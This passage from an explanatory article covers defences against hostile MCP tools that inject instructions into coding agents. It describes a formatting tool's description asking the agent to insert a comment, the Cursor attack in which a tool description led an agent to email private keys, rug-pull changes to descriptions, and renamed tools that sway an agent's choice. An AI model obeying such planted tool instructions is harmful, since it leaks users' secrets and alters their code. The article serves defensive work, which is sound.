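They also had a model repeatedly rename a tool's functions and variables to make the agent prefer that tool to an equally good rival. Over 15 rounds, the agent chose the renamed tool between 44.7% and 67.4% of the time, where 50% would mean no preference. The researchers stress that the rate didn't rise steadily, but this is only partly reassuring, because an attacker needs just one set of names that works and the highest rate was well above 50%.

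TrustDesc is cheap to run. With Gemini 3 Flash, generating a new description took about 26 seconds and cost 1.3 cents. The slowest model took 97 seconds, and the most expensive cost about 11 cents. The full-length descriptions added only 0.3% to the cost of the agent's tasks.

TrustDesc's main limitation is that it needs the source code. The researchers drew 20 servers at random and had to drop eight because they were remote or required paid accounts. Users of such servers would get no protection. TrustDesc also assumes that the code isn't malicious, and it leaves the tool's results unchanged. If the formatting tool returned the request for a comment along with the tidied code, the agent would still read it.

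TrustDesc may also remove useful advice from honest authors, because it drops claims it can't test. For example, a quick test wouldn't confirm that a shopping tool's baskets expire after 24 hours.

### Limiting what one tool can make another do

A client can also limit the agent's actions, whatever the model decides. *MCP Colors* (Willison, 2025) describes a scheme by Tim Kellogg in which a tool is red if it exposes the agent to text that may be hostile, and blue if it can do something an attacker must never trigger, such as making a payment. The client then stops the agent from using both kinds together.

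Let $R_t = 1$ if the context $C_t$ contains text from a red tool, and let $B$ be the set of blue actions. The client blocks the agent's next action $y_t$ whenever

$$R_t = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad y_t \in B$$

This works well when an agent reads a hostile web page halfway through a task, because the agent can still take blue actions until it opens the page. It works less well against a hostile tool, whose description is usually in the context from the start. In that case $R_0 = 1$, and the agent can't take any blue action during the conversation.

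If writing a file counts as blue, the rule prevents the formatting tool's comment but also stops the coding agent from writing any code. If it doesn't, the agent can still write the date parser with the comment in it.

A narrower rule can check where a particular value came from. In the Cursor email attack, the address came from the addition tool's description, not the user. A client that sent email only to addresses in the user's request or address book would have stopped the attack. Such a rule is harder to write for a comment in a program, because most of what an agent puts in a file doesn't come word for word from the user. Ye, Zhang and colleagues note that it is generally difficult to write accurate policies for everything an agent might do with its tools.

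MCP has labels that could help a client apply such rules. A server can state whether a tool only reads data, might destroy anything, can safely be called again, or deals with the outside world. But a hostile server can supply false labels, so Model Context Protocol (2026) describes them as hints and says that anyone who needs a guarantee should use network controls or a sandbox. It also points out that the danger of a whole session depends on the combination of tools, which one tool's labels can't describe. In March 2026, no MCP client showed the labels in its approval prompts.

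### Restricted access and separate sessions

Both the agent and any server on the user's machine need a sandbox that limits their file and network access. If only the server is sandboxed, the agent can still read a password file on the server's behalf. Beretta and colleagues suggest running both in containers, which are isolated environments without access to the user's stored credentials.

Sandboxing the agent is the strongest protection against theft. If Cursor's agent had been unable to open the folder with the private keys, the addition tool couldn't have obtained them, however readily the model followed the tool's instructions. A sandbox takes some work to set up, and the agent occasionally fails when it needs something outside it.

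A sandbox does little to prevent hidden content, because a coding agent must be able to write to the project and the formatting tool needs no other access. Even adding the script tag in Pillar's experiment required no network access, because visitors' browsers fetched the script later.

Separate sessions work better here. The developer could write the date parser in a conversation without the formatting tool, then connect the tool in a second conversation and ask the agent only to tidy the finished file. The agent creates no new files while the tool's description is in its context, so it never inserts the comment. A different hostile tool could still tamper with the files it tidies, but the developer would know which session to inspect.

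The developer loses some convenience because the second agent doesn't know what the first one discussed. For formatting, it is even simpler to run an ordinary formatting program from the command line, with no model involved. The program's author would then have to write code to insert the comment, and a developer would see the comment in any file the program changed.

### Checking the result

If every earlier defence fails, the comment is still in the file, and a developer who reads the complete change instead of the agent's summary will find it on the first line. Recognising that it doesn't belong there is harder, because people get used to accepting an agent's work. Asking which part of the request each addition serves helps.

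Programs can catch some additions that people overlook. Editors and GitHub's hidden-text warning can reveal invisible characters. A dependency check can list every package that a change adds and every address it downloads from, which would have drawn attention to the altered lock file in Trail of Bits' experiment. A similar check can list new script tags. None of these would flag the formatting tool's comment, which uses ordinary letters and loads nothing.

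A program can also compare the agent's work with the user's request. *Your Agent Can Defend Itself against Backdoor Attacks* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes ReAgent, a system that checks whether each of an agent's actions fits its stated reasoning. ReAgent then has the model reconstruct the user's request from that reasoning and compares this version with the original. In one test with GPT-3.5-Turbo, 4% of attacks got past ReAgent, while more than 90% got past the other defences.

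Those attacks were training-time backdoors that had conspicuous effects, such as deleting files. Adding a comment to a requested file departs much less from the request. The agent may not mention the comment in its reasoning, and then the reconstructed request would look normal.

### Running the task without the tool

The most direct way to find out what a tool adds is to run the same task with and without it and compare the outputs. In the earlier notation, the two runs are $M(s \oplus p \oplus u; w)$ and $M(s \oplus u; w)$, where $p$ is the tool's definition.

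The developer should compare several runs with the tool and several without it, because an agent rarely writes the same program twice. They should look for features that keep appearing with the tool and never without it, such as a comment, an outside address or a package. The formatting tool is easy to catch this way because its comment is always the same.

Suppose the agent obeys the request in 40% of new files. If the files are independent, the chance that five of them all lack the comment is

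$$(1 - 0.4)^5 \approx 0.08$$

Checking five files would reveal the comment about 92% of the time. The developer should use five different requests, because Shaikh and Montaruli nearly always got the same outcome when they repeated a run.

The test exposes a backdoor only if it includes the trigger. If the backdoor activates when the agent creates a file, five bug fixes in existing files would show no difference. Five new files would show none either if the backdoor also required a particular word. The extra runs cost money, so it makes more sense to run the test when a team adds or updates a tool than for every change.

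### Three versions of the formatting tool

The tool's author could put the request for a comment in the description from the start, add it after approval, or return it in a tool result. The table shows how each defence would probably do against each version. These verdicts are inferences from how the defences work, because no published study has tested this tool.

| Defence | In the description from the start | Added to the description later | In a tool result |
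|---|---|---|---|
| Scan before connecting | Probably catches it | Misses it unless the scan is repeated | Misses it |
| Reading the full description | Catches it | Misses it | Misses it |
| Pinning | Misses it | Catches it | Misses it |
| Model trained to rank instructions | May refuse it | May refuse it | May refuse it, perhaps more often |
| Description rewritten from the code | Removes it | Removes it | Misses it |
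| Sandbox | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |
| Separate session for the tool | Prevents the comment | Prevents the comment | Prevents the comment |
| Reading the full change | Catches it if the reviewer questions the line | The same | The same |
| Comparison without the tool | Probably catches it | Only if run again after the change | Only if the agent calls the tool before creating a file |

Most defences that examine a tool's description do not work against the third version. Clients can also scan results, but they cannot pin them, because a result can be different every time. The defences that work against all three versions either keep the tool away from new files or examine what the agent wrote.

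### What the MCP specification requires

The current Model Context Protocol specification dates from 28 July 2026. It separates rules that a client must follow from recommendations that it should follow unless it has a good reason not to. The protocol's *Security Best Practices* adds rules, mostly about logins and about servers that run on the user's machine.

| What a client does | Status |
|---|---|
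| Treats a tool's annotations as untrusted unless the server is trusted | Required |
| Shows the complete command, warns of the danger and gets approval before a one-click installation of a local server | Required by the security guidance |
| Makes clear which tools the model can use | Recommended |
| Lets a person refuse tool calls | Recommended |
| Asks for confirmation of sensitive operations and shows a tool's inputs before the call | Recommended |
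| Checks results before the model reads them, and keeps a log of tool use | Recommended |
| Runs local servers in a sandbox with limited file and network access | Recommended by the security guidance |
| Shows the full description, pins it, or asks again when it changes | Not mentioned |

The defences in the last row deal most directly with hostile descriptions. A client could follow every rule in the specification and still pass the formatting tool's request to the model without showing it to anyone. The specification does have a rule that makes clients reject a tool because of its definition, but that rule concerns badly formed settings for web headers.

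The specification's overview, in a draft from shortly before the release, is more strictly worded and says that applications must get the user's explicit consent before calling any tool. But that "must" is in lower case, and the same page explains that such words are binding only in capitals. The page also says that the protocol itself can't enforce these principles.

Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists new rules in the July revision on logins and on storing copies of tool lists, but none on detecting altered descriptions. Leaving detection to clients is defensible, because a program that runs unattended can't show anyone a dialog, and a company that writes all its own servers may not need one. However, pinning doesn't require a dialog, and a client can do it without the server's help.

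By March 2026, the maintainers were considering five open proposals for new labels on tools, including one from GitHub and OpenAI on trust and sensitive data. A working group is also discussing whether tool results should carry labels, according to Model Context Protocol. These labels could help clients decide when to be careful, but they would still come from the server.

Some products go further than the specification. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway*, for example, describes a checkpoint between clients and servers that hashes each tool's description and input schema to detect rug pulls. Users have to check whether their own client does anything similar.

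### Practical steps

For an individual developer:

1. Decide whether the agent needs the tool. An ordinary program can format code without a model.
2. Get the tool through its maker's official site, and fix the version if it runs on your machine.
3. Read the full description and parameters in an editor that shows invisible characters, and switch off any tools you don't need.
4. Keep passwords and keys where the agent can't read them.
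5. Connect the tool only for tasks that need it, in a separate conversation if possible.
6. Read the complete change before you accept it, and look for anything the task didn't require.
7. If you find something odd, disconnect the tool and search your older files for the same addition.

For a team:

1. Keep a list of approved servers, and make one person responsible for each.
2. Scan every new tool, then store a hash of its full definition with the project. Block the tool if the definition changes, until somebody has read the new text.
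3. Run a few typical tasks with and without each new or updated tool, and compare the results.
4. Run agents and local servers in sandboxes, without access to production systems.
5. List new packages, outside addresses and invisible characters automatically in every proposed change.
6. Have someone other than the person who ran the agent review the full change.
7. Log the tool descriptions and results that each agent received, so that you can trace an unwanted addition to the tool that caused it.
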